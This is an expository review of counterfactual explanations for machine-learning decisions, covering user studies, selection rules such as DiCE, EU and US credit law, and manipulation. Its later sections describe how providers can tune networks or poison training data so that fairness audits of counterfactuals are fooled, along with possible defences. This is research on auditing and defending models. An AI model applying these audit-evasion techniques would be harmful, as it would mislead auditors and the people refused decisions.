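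Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether people take counterfactuals about a model as facts about causes in the world. They asked 93 people in Britain and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, some of which plausibly raise pay, such as education. Others seem irrelevant, such as owning an office plant, or are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse.

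One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also got a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, whether people with each factor earn more and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to raise his salary.

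People who had seen counterfactuals were more willing to recommend the change than either of the other groups. Yet they did not rate the factors as significantly better predictors of salary than people who knew only the prediction did. Tešić and Hahn conclude that counterfactuals changed people's beliefs about what causes high pay, beyond any change in their beliefs about what correlates with it. The effect was small, and group membership accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. It came from the seven less plausible factors. Recommendation ratings for education and working sector were already high, and counterfactuals did not raise them significantly.

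A second experiment with 271 people replicated the result and tested a correction. Some participants also read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations describe those correlations, not what causes higher pay. Participants who saw counterfactuals with the note were no more willing to recommend the changes than those who saw only the prediction.

Tešić and Hahn invented the AI system and its counterfactuals, and a real model would rarely treat an office plant as enough on its own. The ratings also measure what people would recommend, which is only an indirect sign of what they believe about causes. But the mistake still matters for real explanations. The refused applicant could reasonably move to a favoured postcode, because the bank's model would then approve her, but she would be wrong to conclude that the move made her any better at repaying a loan.

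### Judges and a risk score

Most participants in these experiments were lay people, but Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, studied eight sitting judges in two American states who already used a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. The score uses a defendant's age, the pending charge and seven facts about past dealings with the courts to estimate the risk of a new arrest or a missed hearing. A table then turns the estimates into a recommendation about whether to release the defendant before trial, and on what conditions.

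The researchers built realistic cases from records in Iowa. For each case, the judges thought aloud and made a decision, then saw each single change to the defendant's record that would have produced a different recommendation, such as one fewer missed hearing or an additional pending charge. They could then revise their decision. The judges completed an average of 4.4 cases in about an hour.

All eight judges at first took the hypothetical changes as new facts about the defendant. Some were baffled that the defendant's record had apparently become both better and worse, and others wanted to know what the new pending charge was. Once the researchers explained that nothing about the defendant had changed, the judges ignored the counterfactuals. After the first four interviews, the researchers added a live presentation with examples of how a judge might use the information. Nearly all of the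 next four judges could explain a counterfactual well when asked, but they still made the same mistake when they turned to the cases, and then ignored the counterfactuals.

The misreading is dangerous because a judge could detain someone over a hypothetical conviction mentioned in an explanation. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training contributes to it. Judges often ask what would have happened if a defendant had acted differently, but not what would have happened if he had a different record.

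Ignoring the counterfactuals is easier to defend, since several judges paid little attention to the score anyway and had already decided each case before the counterfactuals appeared. One judge described the kind of use the researchers had hoped for, which was to question the score and ask somebody to explain it if a single change moved the recommendation several steps. The study is too small to show how common either reaction is, and reading cases on a screen is different from hearing from lawyers in court.

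### Computed quality and human ratings

Since user tests are expensive, developers usually judge counterfactuals by metrics they can compute, such as how many features change or how far the counterfactual is from the original case. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such metrics match people's ratings. The researchers used prototype-guided search to generate 85 counterfactuals about whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. They had 167 people rate the counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. Each counterfactual got about 24 sets of ratings, which the researchers averaged into one score and compared with seven computed metrics.

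Across all 85, only one of the seven metrics correlated significantly with the score. This was the trust score, which measures how much closer the counterfactual is to real cases of its new class than to cases of any other class. Its correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The other six had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1. The results also varied by subject. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes had moderate to strong negative correlations with several ratings. For obesity, other metrics had positive correlations, and for heart disease no correlation was significant.

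The direction of these results is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so a low number is a good rating, and Liedeker and colleagues don't mention reversing it. They take the negative correlations for mushrooms to mean that people prefer fewer and smaller changes. If they didn't reverse the scale, the correlations mean that people preferred more and larger changes, and that counterfactuals with higher trust scores got worse ratings. Understandability had the lowest average of the five ratings, at 1.87, which would be odd if low numbers were bad. The match is weak and inconsistent either way.

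Combining metrics didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of statistical model and measured how well each predicted ratings that weren't used to fit it. The best kind of model averaged −0.47, which is worse than the score of 0 from guessing the average rating every time. But the study had only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per subject, so it could reliably detect only strong correlations. Individual raters also agreed little with each other, which limits how closely any metric could match them.

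The ratings also don't show what people learned, since nobody in the study had to predict the model's decisions. A metric could match ratings poorly and still pick out explanations that teach people something. Delaney and colleagues studied the counterfactuals people produce themselves. They asked people to explain a classifier's mistakes on handwritten digits and doodles by changing the images. People made larger changes than the algorithms do, towards a typical example of the right class. Kuhl and colleagues (2022) reported that people doing an abstract task learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from plausible ones.

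*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) points out that, in credit decisions, a recipient may disagree with the model's designer about how much effort a change takes. After a pilot with 20 people and a two-day study with 41, it proposes a two-stage model of how people evaluate and choose counterfactuals, in which the effort a change takes differs from person to person.

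### When the provider has an interest in the choice

No provider with something to gain chose the counterfactuals in these experiments. Tešić and Hahn gave a counterfactual for every factor, and Yacoby and colleagues showed every single change that mattered. Röber and colleagues, Bove, and Liedeker and colleagues used algorithms to choose them.

Röber and colleagues came closest to selective explanation, though unintentionally. To keep their counterfactuals realistic, they didn't let the search change a house's postal area, energy efficiency or status as a monument, so no counterfactual in their study could mention these three of the ten features. The invented bank could leave out postcodes in the same way. The researchers did not report whether participants concluded that the model ignored the missing features.

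Researchers could test whether people conclude that a model ignores a feature when its counterfactuals never mention it. They could train a model that uses postcodes, then give one group counterfactuals drawn at random and another group counterfactuals with every mention of postcodes removed. Participants would first say whether they think the postcode matters, and then predict the decisions for two applicants who differ only in postcode. The calculation in the previous section gives the right answer for a recipient who knows how the provider chooses counterfactuals, but nobody has measured how much real recipients' conclusions differ from it.

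The same design could test whether several filtered counterfactuals mislead people more than one does. Bove's participants understood more when they saw several, but nobody had filtered those counterfactuals to hide a feature. The design could also test whether a warning like Tešić and Hahn's would work against selection. Their note corrected a mistake about what a counterfactual means, whereas a warning that the provider chose the explanation would have to make people think about the explanations they weren't shown.

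The participants were also mostly reasoning about somebody else, such as Swann, Tom or a made-up defendant. Someone who has just been refused by a bank may be more suspicious of its explanation, or more eager to act on it.

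## Rules for choosing which counterfactual to report

A provider who is free to pick any true explanation can steer the recipient. Researchers have therefore proposed rules that narrow the choice, and some laws narrow it too. Whether a rule helps the recipient depends on why she wants the explanation.

### Recourse and contestation need different counterfactuals

The table compares what recourse and contestation need, starting with the difference in features that Huang and Grote pointed out:

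| | Recourse | Contestation |
|---|---|---|
| Features that may change | Those she can change | Any, including those the provider has no right to use |
| Size of the change | As little effort as possible | Unimportant if the feature is off limits |
| Side effects, such as losing years in a job | Must be included | Can be ignored |
| Model that must decide differently | The one in use when she reapplies | The one that refused her |

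The applicant refused by the hypothetical bank would therefore want the counterfactual about a pay rise in her current job if she plans to reapply, and the one about the postcode if she plans to complain.

A list of forbidden features would cover only some complaints. In one of Huang and Grote's cases, a hospital model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not if he ate meat. Diet is a reasonable feature to use because vegan food tends to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't hold for him. The counterfactual about his diet gives him grounds to contest the prediction, which the hospital couldn't have known without his diagnosis. Huang and Grote add that such evidence only has to be strong enough to trigger a review, not to prove that the decision was wrong.

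### A distance function published in advance

If the bank publishes its distance function before anyone applies and always reports the nearest counterfactual, it can no longer tell one applicant to pay off debt and another with the same record to stay five more years in her job. It also has to publish its target score, the inputs it holds fixed and its search method, since each can change the result. An exact search leaves the bank a choice only when several counterfactuals are equally near. If the search is hill climbing from a random start, the bank could still rerun it until it got an answer it liked.

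The bank still chooses the distance function, and it can work out beforehand what it will tell applicants. If it uses Manhattan distance, divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation from the earlier table, and freezes the postcode because the formula can't handle it, then one extra point adds 0.1 to the distance through income, 0.2 through debt and 0.25 through years in the job. Income always gives the shortest distance, so the bank tells every refused applicant about income and nothing else. If it divides by standard deviations instead, a point adds 0.025 through debt and 0.05 through income. Applicants then hear about their debt, and about income only if paying off the whole debt isn't enough. The bank doesn't mention the postcode under either function.

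As with the persuasion rule described earlier, publishing this rule protects an applicant who understands how the bank chooses which counterfactual to report. The rule is easy to apply, but it is the same for everyone, and Barocas and colleagues pointed out that the easiest change depends on the applicant's circumstances.

### A diverse set

A provider can also report several counterfactuals that differ from one another. The usual method is DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built by extending the objective of Wachter and colleagues. DiCE looks for a whole set at once and makes this sum as small as possible:

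average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the actual input − λ₂ × diversity

DiCE penalizes counterfactuals that fall short of the wanted decision. The penalty reaches zero only when the model gives that decision a probability of about 73%, so DiCE tends to aim past the decision threshold and can suggest larger changes than the decision requires.

To measure diversity, DiCE fills a square table with the value 1/(1 + distance) for every pair of counterfactuals in the set and takes the table's determinant, a single number computed from all its entries. For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, this is

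1 − 1/(1 + d)²

The result is 0 if the two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as the distance between them grows. In larger sets, the diversity is also 0 if any two members are identical.

For numerical features, DiCE divides each change by the median absolute deviation and averages over the features. Leaving out the postcode, the table compares four pairs that the invented bank could give the refused applicant. The last three columns give the total for three values of λ₂, with λ₁ set to 1 and no miss, and the lowest total wins:

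| Pair | Average distance | Diversity | λ₂ = 0.1 | λ₂ = 1 | λ₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income £50,000; income £49,000 with £1,000 less debt | 0.35 | 0.17 | **0.33** | 0.18 | −0.52 |
| Income £50,000; debt £2,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.43 | **−0.25** | −3.25 |
| Income £50,000; eight years in job | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −3.35 |
| Debt £2,000; eight years in job | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.67 | −0.09 | **−3.45** |

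If λ₂ is low, she gets two versions of nearly the same advice, and if it is high, the advice leaves out income, which is the nearest change. The provider chooses the weights. InterpretML, the project that publishes the DiCE software, documents settings for both weights and for the range in which each feature may vary. The measure of diversity is also a choice. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) mentions one based on the average distance between pairs.

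Mothilal and colleagues found that some of their sets of counterfactuals suggested changing race or gender, which exposed bias in the model. A provider can prevent this by not letting DiCE change those features.

Mothilal and colleagues tested their sets of counterfactuals on four datasets, including loan and bail records. To stand in for a recipient, they wrote a program that used the original case and its counterfactuals to predict the model's decisions on nearby cases. It assumed that the model treats each nearby case like the most similar of these examples. The program predicted the model about as well as LIME, a method designed to approximate a model near one case. A person might not apply this rule so mechanically, but Bove's participants did understand more when they saw several counterfactuals, as the last section described.

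Two almost identical applicants may also get quite different sets of counterfactuals. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) compares DiCE, which it calls the de facto standard, with a method designed to reduce this problem, and reports that the new method did better on most measures. A set also takes longer to read and reveals more about the model than a single counterfactual does.

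### The best compromise among several algorithms

Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals*, argue against giving people a long list, citing research in which too many options made people choose worse. They run nine algorithms, including DiCE and FACE, and reduce the results to one counterfactual. In their example from the Adult census data, the person is a 24-year-old, unmarried, self-employed man:

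1. The nine algorithms return 82 counterfactuals.
2. Five don't change the model's prediction, which leaves 77.
3. Another 18 change his race, sex or native country, which leaves 59.
4. Of these, 46 are dominated, meaning that another counterfactual is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining 13 form what economists call the Pareto front.
5. The method combines the best value found for each criterion into an imaginary "ideal point" and picks the counterfactual closest to it. This one changes only his capital gains, from 0 to 17,327.

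The criteria are closeness to the original case, closeness to real records, and the share of neighbouring records that get the new decision. By default, the method weights them equally.

Step 3 removed 18 counterfactuals, 17 of which changed his race. Removing those 17 makes sense for recourse, but someone looking for discrimination would want to see them first. They wouldn't prove discrimination, as the earlier WIT example showed, but the rule removes them before anyone can check.

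The choice also depends on which algorithms take part, even if their own results never win. In this invented example, a low number is good on both criteria. The method rescales each criterion so that the best value is 0 and the worst is 1, and adds the two:

| Counterfactual | Distance from applicant | Distance from real records | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | **0.48** | 0.37 |
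| B | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | **0.32** |
| C | 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 31 | 1 | | 1.00 |

If an algorithm that produces D, a very distant counterfactual, is added, the rule selects B instead of A. A provider who prefers B could add that algorithm and truthfully report that it followed the rule. To rule this out, the provider would have to publish the list of algorithms, their settings and the criteria.

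In tests on four datasets, this was the only method that always found a counterfactual without forbidden changes. It had the best average rank across seven measures, though it was seldom best on any single one. The comparison favours it somewhat, since three of the seven measures are the criteria it uses to choose. Picking at random from the nine algorithms' results did worse, which suggests that the selection itself improved the scores. Stefanowski adds that people could look through the whole Pareto front when it is small. Validity is the only measure of counterfactuals that researchers agree on, so there is no agreed set of criteria for choosing among them.

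### Scoring features instead of reporting one change

A provider can summarise many possible changes instead of choosing one to report. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) defines a feature's score as the share of possible changes to it that would lead to the desired decision. A score of 0 means changing this feature alone can't lead to that decision, and a score of 1 means any possible change to it would.

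For the refused applicant, suppose the bank considers incomes up to £100,000 and debts up to £60,000, both in whole thousands, and lets her years in the job rise to 40 but not fall:

| Feature | Possible changes | Changes that lead to approval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100 | 51 | 0.51 |
| Years in job | 37 | 33 | 0.89 |
| Debt | 60 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

This rule ranks the postcode first, which the nearest counterfactual did not show. But if the bank decides that people can't be expected to move, the postcode drops off the list. The ranking also depends on the limits the bank sets. If it allowed incomes up to £1 million, income would score 0.95 and rank above years in the job. Debt scores lowest because few of the possible debts are small enough to change the decision, though paying off £10,000 may be the easiest change for someone with savings. Cheon and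 colleagues suggest weighting changes by difficulty, which requires another cost function that is open to dispute.

They compared their scores with the lists of important features that lenders commonly produce with SHAP or LIME. On American home equity data, a simple linear model refused 56.1% of people. Of those refused, 41.0% could have reversed the decision by changing one feature and 36.8% only by changing several together, while 22.2% couldn't have reversed it at all. For 77.3% of those refused, none of SHAP's top four features would have reversed the decision if changed alone. Among the 41.0% who could have reversed it by changing one feature, SHAP listed such a feature for about 55% and LIME for about 18%.

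A score leaves out the size and direction of the change. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant using 99% of his available credit. A model would approve him if he cut this to 66%, but not if he cut it to 55%. Another applicant, who earns $4,100 a month, would get a loan only if he earned at least $581 less. A counterfactual would give the figure and make the model's strange behavior obvious.

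The scores are poorly suited to helping people contest decisions. When no change could reverse a refusal, Cheon and colleagues propose withholding the explanation and informing developers or regulators. Their example is a model that refuses everyone aged 60 or over, however much they have saved. Under this proposal, a 65-year-old would get no explanation, although he has especially strong grounds to contest the refusal.

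### Questions from the recipient

Huang and Grote propose letting the recipient choose the contrast. She asks the model a limited number of questions, such as "Would I have got the loan in a favoured postcode?", and gets true answers. This prevents explanation hacking, in which the provider picks the explanation that suits it. The recipient can also use facts about herself that the provider doesn't have.

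She may also be told that she would still have been refused, which she couldn't learn from an ordinary counterfactual explanation. The feature could still matter in combination with another, as in the earlier example of the white man.

Recipients may not know what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. He knew his diagnosis but may not have realised that it affected his results. Huang and Grote therefore propose case workers who know the model, the law and earlier complaints, and who could suggest questions much as a doctor asks a patient about a headache. A recipient who can ask only a few questions could start with her most plausible suspicion or spread them over different kinds of feature, such as demographic and financial ones.

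The number of questions has to be limited because enough answers let someone copy the model or infer private information from it. Suppose a competitor of the invented bank knows that higher income, more years in the job and less debt help. With at most 17 yes-or-no questions, it could test the postcode and find the smallest sufficient change in each of the other three by repeatedly halving the range. This assumes a search of up to £100,000 of income and 40 years in the job. The refused applicant needs only one question to confirm her suspicion about the postcode. A limit of five would be enough for her and would slow down a single copier, although several applicants could pool their answers.

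Employing case workers costs money, and Huang and Grote expect people who understand a model to adjust their records to suit it, which is easier for those who are already well off. Providers may object that nobody demands this much openness from human decision-makers. Huang and Grote leave open how much burden is acceptable, but they point out that the alternatives, such as independent safety testing of models, give the individual no part in the process.

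### European law

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The main judgment on its meaning is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her, including her score, suggested that her credit was very good.

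The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the person assessed had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation is mainly meant to let people contest a decision. It must be concise and intelligible, so it can't consist of a complex formula or a description of every step. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the controller used, and how. The Court added that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell them how far a variation in their data would have changed the result.

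The Court approved of counterfactuals but did not require them, and it set no rule for choosing among them. But the duty to explain which data were used limits what a provider may leave out. If the bank in the example mentions only the £50,000, the applicant can't tell that it also used her debt and postcode, so that explanation would probably not be enough. A bank that claims a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

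Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision". According to Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, systems for judging creditworthiness count as high-risk. The article also covers decisions that a human finalizes, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The "main elements" requirement would stop the bank from offering a trivial reason, but the bank could still argue that the postcode was a minor element.

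It is not entirely clear when Article 86 of the EU AI Act starts to apply. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide written before the Act was amended in 2026, gives 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems like credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that systems already on the market before that month will have to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies them later. If the same exemption covers Article 86, a bank could avoid it for years by keeping an old model.

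### American credit law

Of these laws, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, together with Regulation B, which implements it, restricts the choice of reason most directly. Lenders must give the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. Under the official commentary, as it stood in 2025, they may not leave out a principal reason even if the applicant wouldn't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but according to it, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

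The reasons do not have to be counterfactuals. A lender may write "length of employment" without saying how much longer would have been enough, or even that longer is better. The lender may also choose among methods for finding the principal reasons. One method the commentary accepts is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants and report the factors where she falls furthest short.

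Suppose the invented bank uses this method, and the typical income, years and debt from the earlier example are also the averages. The refused applicant falls six points short on income, five on debt and four on years in the job. About 30% of applicants live in a favoured postcode, which is worth ten points, so the average applicant gets three points for postcode and she falls three short. She learns that her postcode counted against her only if the bank reports four reasons. If it reports three, it can say that the postcode was not a principal reason.

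## Models tuned so that their counterfactuals mislead

Rules about which counterfactual to report don't stop the provider from changing the model itself. A bank could publish its search method, run it faithfully for every applicant, and still have trained the model so that the search gives misleading results. Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that this is possible.

Slack and colleagues targeted a common test for discrimination. An auditor computes a counterfactual for every refused person and compares the average distance to it across groups. If women have to change more than men to get a loan, recourse is less fair to them. Slack and colleagues trained neural networks that look nearly fair in this test. But when they altered the favoured group's inputs very slightly, the same search returned much nearer counterfactuals for that group. A dishonest provider could leave the inputs alone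 during the audit and alter them afterwards for the people it wants to help.

### Why a slight alteration changes the answer

The weakness is in hill-climbing search, which usually starts from the person's own record and stops when no small step improves the result. Suppose the invented bank has replaced its formula with a neural network, and an applicant asks to repay her loan over 60 months. The network would approve her at 58 months or fewer, because the bank gets its money back sooner, and at 100 months or more, because her instalments are smaller. Between 58 and 100 months, her score is lowest at about 59.5 months.

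If the search starts at 60 months, her score improves a little as the term gets longer, so the search lengthens it to 100 and stops. If the search starts at 59 months, her score improves as the term gets shorter, so the search stops at 58. Both counterfactuals are valid, but the first is 40 months from what she asked for and the second is only 2. Mathematicians call such a stopping point a local minimum.

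This can happen by accident in any complicated model. Slack and colleagues tuned their networks to make it happen reliably and in favour of one group. In their illustration, a loan model gives men and women similar counterfactuals, but changing a man's age by half a year makes his much easier to achieve. The telltale sign is that two almost identical inputs get counterfactuals at very different distances.

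### What the audit misses

The main experiment used Communities and Crime, a dataset about places in the United States with 99 features. The model predicts whether a community has violent crime, and a high-risk rating could cost a community funding. The protected group was communities where more than half the residents are black. Slack and colleagues trained one network against each of four searches. Distances are averages for communities rated high-risk, and they are comparable only within a row because the searches don't all use the same distance function:

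| Search | Mostly black communities | Other communities | Gap | Others, altered input | Cost reduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 0.37 | 1.76 | 20.1 times | 80.9% |
| The same, adjusted for sparsity | 54.16 | 52.05 | 2.12 | 22.59 | 2.3 times | 77.9% |
| Prototype-guided | 22.35 | 22.65 | 0.30 | 8.50 | 2.6 times | 79.2% |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 6.99 | 9.57 | 4.5 times | 81.1% |

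With the first search, an auditor would see a gap of about 1% between the groups and no sign that the favoured group could get counterfactuals 20 times closer. The attack on DiCE was easier to detect, because an auditor would see that mostly black communities had to change 16% more than the others. DiCE returned four counterfactuals for each case, and Slack and colleagues counted only the closest one, so asking for several did not prevent the manipulation.

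The alterations were small, totaling between 0.46 and 1.73 standard deviations across all features. To check that the tuning was responsible, Slack and colleagues also ran the searches on an ordinary network. On that network, the alteration slightly increased the average distance for the search of Wachter and colleagues, from 19.11 to 21.39.

The ordinary network had a larger gap between the groups' visible distances, 22.70 for mostly black communities against 19.11 for the others, so the tuned network looked fairer. But tuning increased the visible distances for both groups, from 22.70 to 35.68 for mostly black communities. Their distances also rose under the sparse search and DiCE. A community that trusted the tuned network's counterfactual would attempt a much larger change than the ordinary network would have required.

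Other routine checks would not have exposed the tuning either. The ordinary network was right 81.2% of the time, and the tuned ones 77.9% to 81.1%. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), a workshop version of the work, reports that the accuracy of all the tuned models was within 1% of the ordinary one's, but the full paper's figures show a drop of up to 3.3 points. For two of the searches, Slack and colleagues also compared the counterfactuals with real low-risk communities. The visible counterfactuals were only slightly less realistic than the ordinary network's, and the hidden ones were more realistic.

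The size of the effect depends on the data. On German credit records, where the search could change only seven numerical features, the hidden counterfactuals were roughly twice as close. On the larger Adult dataset, with DiCE, they were 2.1 times as close. Slack and colleagues suggest that having more features makes it easier to hide counterfactuals in a network.

### Three defences and their price

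Slack and colleagues first tried starting the search somewhere else. They started it from the average of the favourably rated cases, from a random point, and from the person's record with random noise added. These are the cost reductions that the tuned networks still achieved on Communities and Crime, where 1 means that altering the input brought no advantage:

| Starting point | Wachter and colleagues | Adjusted for sparsity | Prototype-guided |
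|---|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 20.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Average of favourable cases | 16.9 | 1.15 | 0.74 |
| Random point | 4.3 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| The record plus noise | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.82 |

Noise was the most reliable of the three on this dataset. A random start worsened the result for the sparse search. DiCE, which Slack and colleagues tested only with a random start, was at 3.4.

They describe noise as reducing accuracy, because the network tuned against the first search fell to 75.3%. But this loss affects only a provider who tunes a network to mislead. Accuracy differs from one starting point to the next, so each figure must belong to a separately tuned network, and an honest provider can add noise to its search without changing its model. With the other two searches, noise worked even though the tuned networks were about 80% accurate. The real drawback is that a noisy search can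 give a different counterfactual each time, so a provider could rerun it and choose which result to report unless the auditor picks the noise.

The second defence is to let the search change fewer features. Slack and colleagues removed ten at a time at random, from 99 down to 59, and tuned a new network at each stage. The hidden advantage shrank until they could no longer produce it, with little effect on accuracy. But this defence also gives a provider who wants to hide the model's use of race another excuse for leaving race out of the search.

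The third is a smaller model. With a quarter of the parameters, the hidden advantage shrank substantially, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. An honest provider that used a smaller model would lose accuracy too. Slack and colleagues recommend the most compact model that is accurate enough for its purpose. The caption to their chart states the reverse, that smaller models hide bias better, but this contradicts their description of the results.

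### What the experiments did not cover

Slack and colleagues assumed they knew which search the auditor would use. They justify this by noting that agencies often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. The assumption is even easier to meet when the provider computes the explanations itself. But Slack and colleagues did not test whether a network tuned against one search also gives misleading counterfactuals under another, so an auditor with a second, undisclosed search might detect the manipulation.

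They also did not report what happens when mostly black communities get the same alteration. Those communities may have had counterfactuals just as close that the search missed. In that case the network would treat both groups alike, and the discrimination would come from the provider's choice of whose inputs to alter.

They tested only neural networks and left out exact searches such as MACE. The 1.76 is the average distance from each community's real record to the counterfactual that the search found from the altered record. That counterfactual is also valid for the real record, so the nearest valid counterfactual is at least as close. An exact search using the same distance function would therefore have reported an average of 1.76 or less, instead of the 35.31 that the hill-climbing search reported. But MACE could take hours for a network of 20 neurons, and according to Jiang, Leofante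 and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, exact search may be practical only for certain kinds of model.

Exact search has a milder weakness. As *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* describes, a slight change to the input can reverse the advice. Suppose the bank approves terms of up to 50 months and terms of 70 months or more. The nearest counterfactual is 50 months for someone who asks for 59, and 70 months for someone who asks for 61. A slight change can't hide a much closer counterfactual, though, because under any ordinary distance function the distance to the nearest one changes by no more than the size of the change to the input. In this example the distance is 9 months in both cases.

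The same paper proves that a provider can avoid losing the nearest counterfactual by returning every counterfactual that is almost as close. If the list includes all those up to 4 months further away than the nearest, it will still contain the original nearest counterfactual after any alteration of less than 2 months. Such a list can be infinitely long, so the paper proposes a short, varied selection, which does not have this guarantee.

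Later researchers have mostly accepted the weakness and studied cases where it arises by accident. The survey by Jiang and colleagues lists 35 methods for making counterfactuals more robust, of which 18 deal with changes to the model, such as retraining, and only five with changes to the input. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) also focuses on whether recourse still works after the model is updated. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* (2023) aims for counterfactuals that change little when the input contains random noise. Stability under random noise is weaker than what Slack and colleagues asked for, because a dishonest provider would deliberately choose an alteration that works.

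Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, studied what happens when a person follows a counterfactual's advice and something else in her circumstances changes. They found that reaching the better decision could then take far more effort than she expected, or become impossible, even though no one had tuned the model to produce misleading counterfactuals.

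### Poisoned training data

Slack and colleagues assumed a provider that controls how it trains its model. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (Artelt, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone who can only add records to the training data can also affect the counterfactuals. The added records move the decision boundary away from one person, a group or everyone, so that the people targeted have to change more to get a better decision. The attack worked on linear models and random forests as well as neural networks, which suggests that a provider can't rule out every manipulation by avoiding neural networks.

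The attack was weaker against groups, probably because the groups overlap so much in the data that it is hard to affect one without the other. It took more added records to change the results of FACE and prototype-guided search, which look for realistic counterfactuals, and in a few settings FACE was unaffected. Accuracy fell as the number of added records grew. Two standard methods for spotting unusual records could not reliably find the added ones, and Artelt and colleagues left defences to future research.

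Poisoning is harder to counter with a better search. In the networks of Slack and colleagues, the search missed a nearby counterfactual. Poisoning moves the decision boundary itself further away, so even an exact search would return a long distance, and that distance would be correct for the model the bank uses. The error is in what the model learned, and finding it requires examining the training data or comparing the model with one trained on clean data.

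### Tuning a model towards better counterfactuals

A developer can also tune a model so that its counterfactuals are more useful. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) argue that much research looks for good counterfactuals for existing models, when the models should be trained to have them. During training, their method computes counterfactuals for some cases and penalises the network when these look unlike real cases that got the wanted decision. It also uses unfinished counterfactuals as training examples, so that tiny changes to an input are less likely to change the decision. The developer can mark features such as age as fixed, which should make the network rely more on features that people can change.

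They compared the method with ordinary training on nine datasets. The headline result, that counterfactuals became up to 90% less implausible, comes from an artificial dataset of points in circles and from one of two measures. On the other measure, the average distance to real cases with the wanted decision, the improvement was about 10% for three of the four real tabular datasets and practically zero for the fourth, Adult.

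Recourse got cheaper on average when the fixed features could not change:

| Dataset | Change in distance with fixed features |
|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | −66% |
| California house prices | −44% |
| Adult | −4%, not significant |
| Credit card defaults | +18% |
| Handwritten digits | +35% |
| Average of all nine datasets | −18% |

Altmeyer and colleagues think distances rose in two cases because plausible counterfactuals are further away than implausible ones, and this outweighed any benefit from fixing features. The search also failed more often than with ordinary training. With no features fixed, it found a valid counterfactual for 68% of the Adult cases, compared with 99%, and for 72% of the credit card cases, compared with 100%. They argue that a longer search would find more, and that a valid counterfactual is of little use anyway if it requires too much of a person.

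The networks became much harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input, usually with little loss of accuracy on ordinary cases. This might make the alteration trick harder, but the main experiments tested whether the decision stayed the same under these changes, whereas Slack and colleagues exploited where the counterfactual search stopped. Nobody tuned these networks to mislead, so the results don't show whether counterfactual training would protect against such tuning.

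Altmeyer and colleagues warn that providers could misuse the method by choosing which features count as fixed so that explanations point to features that some groups find harder to change, such as education. Fixing age doesn't stop the network from using other features that correlate with age. With age fixed, the network stopped using it altogether on the credit card data, but on the Give Me Some Credit data it relied on age more than the ordinary network did.

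### Binding the provider to a procedure

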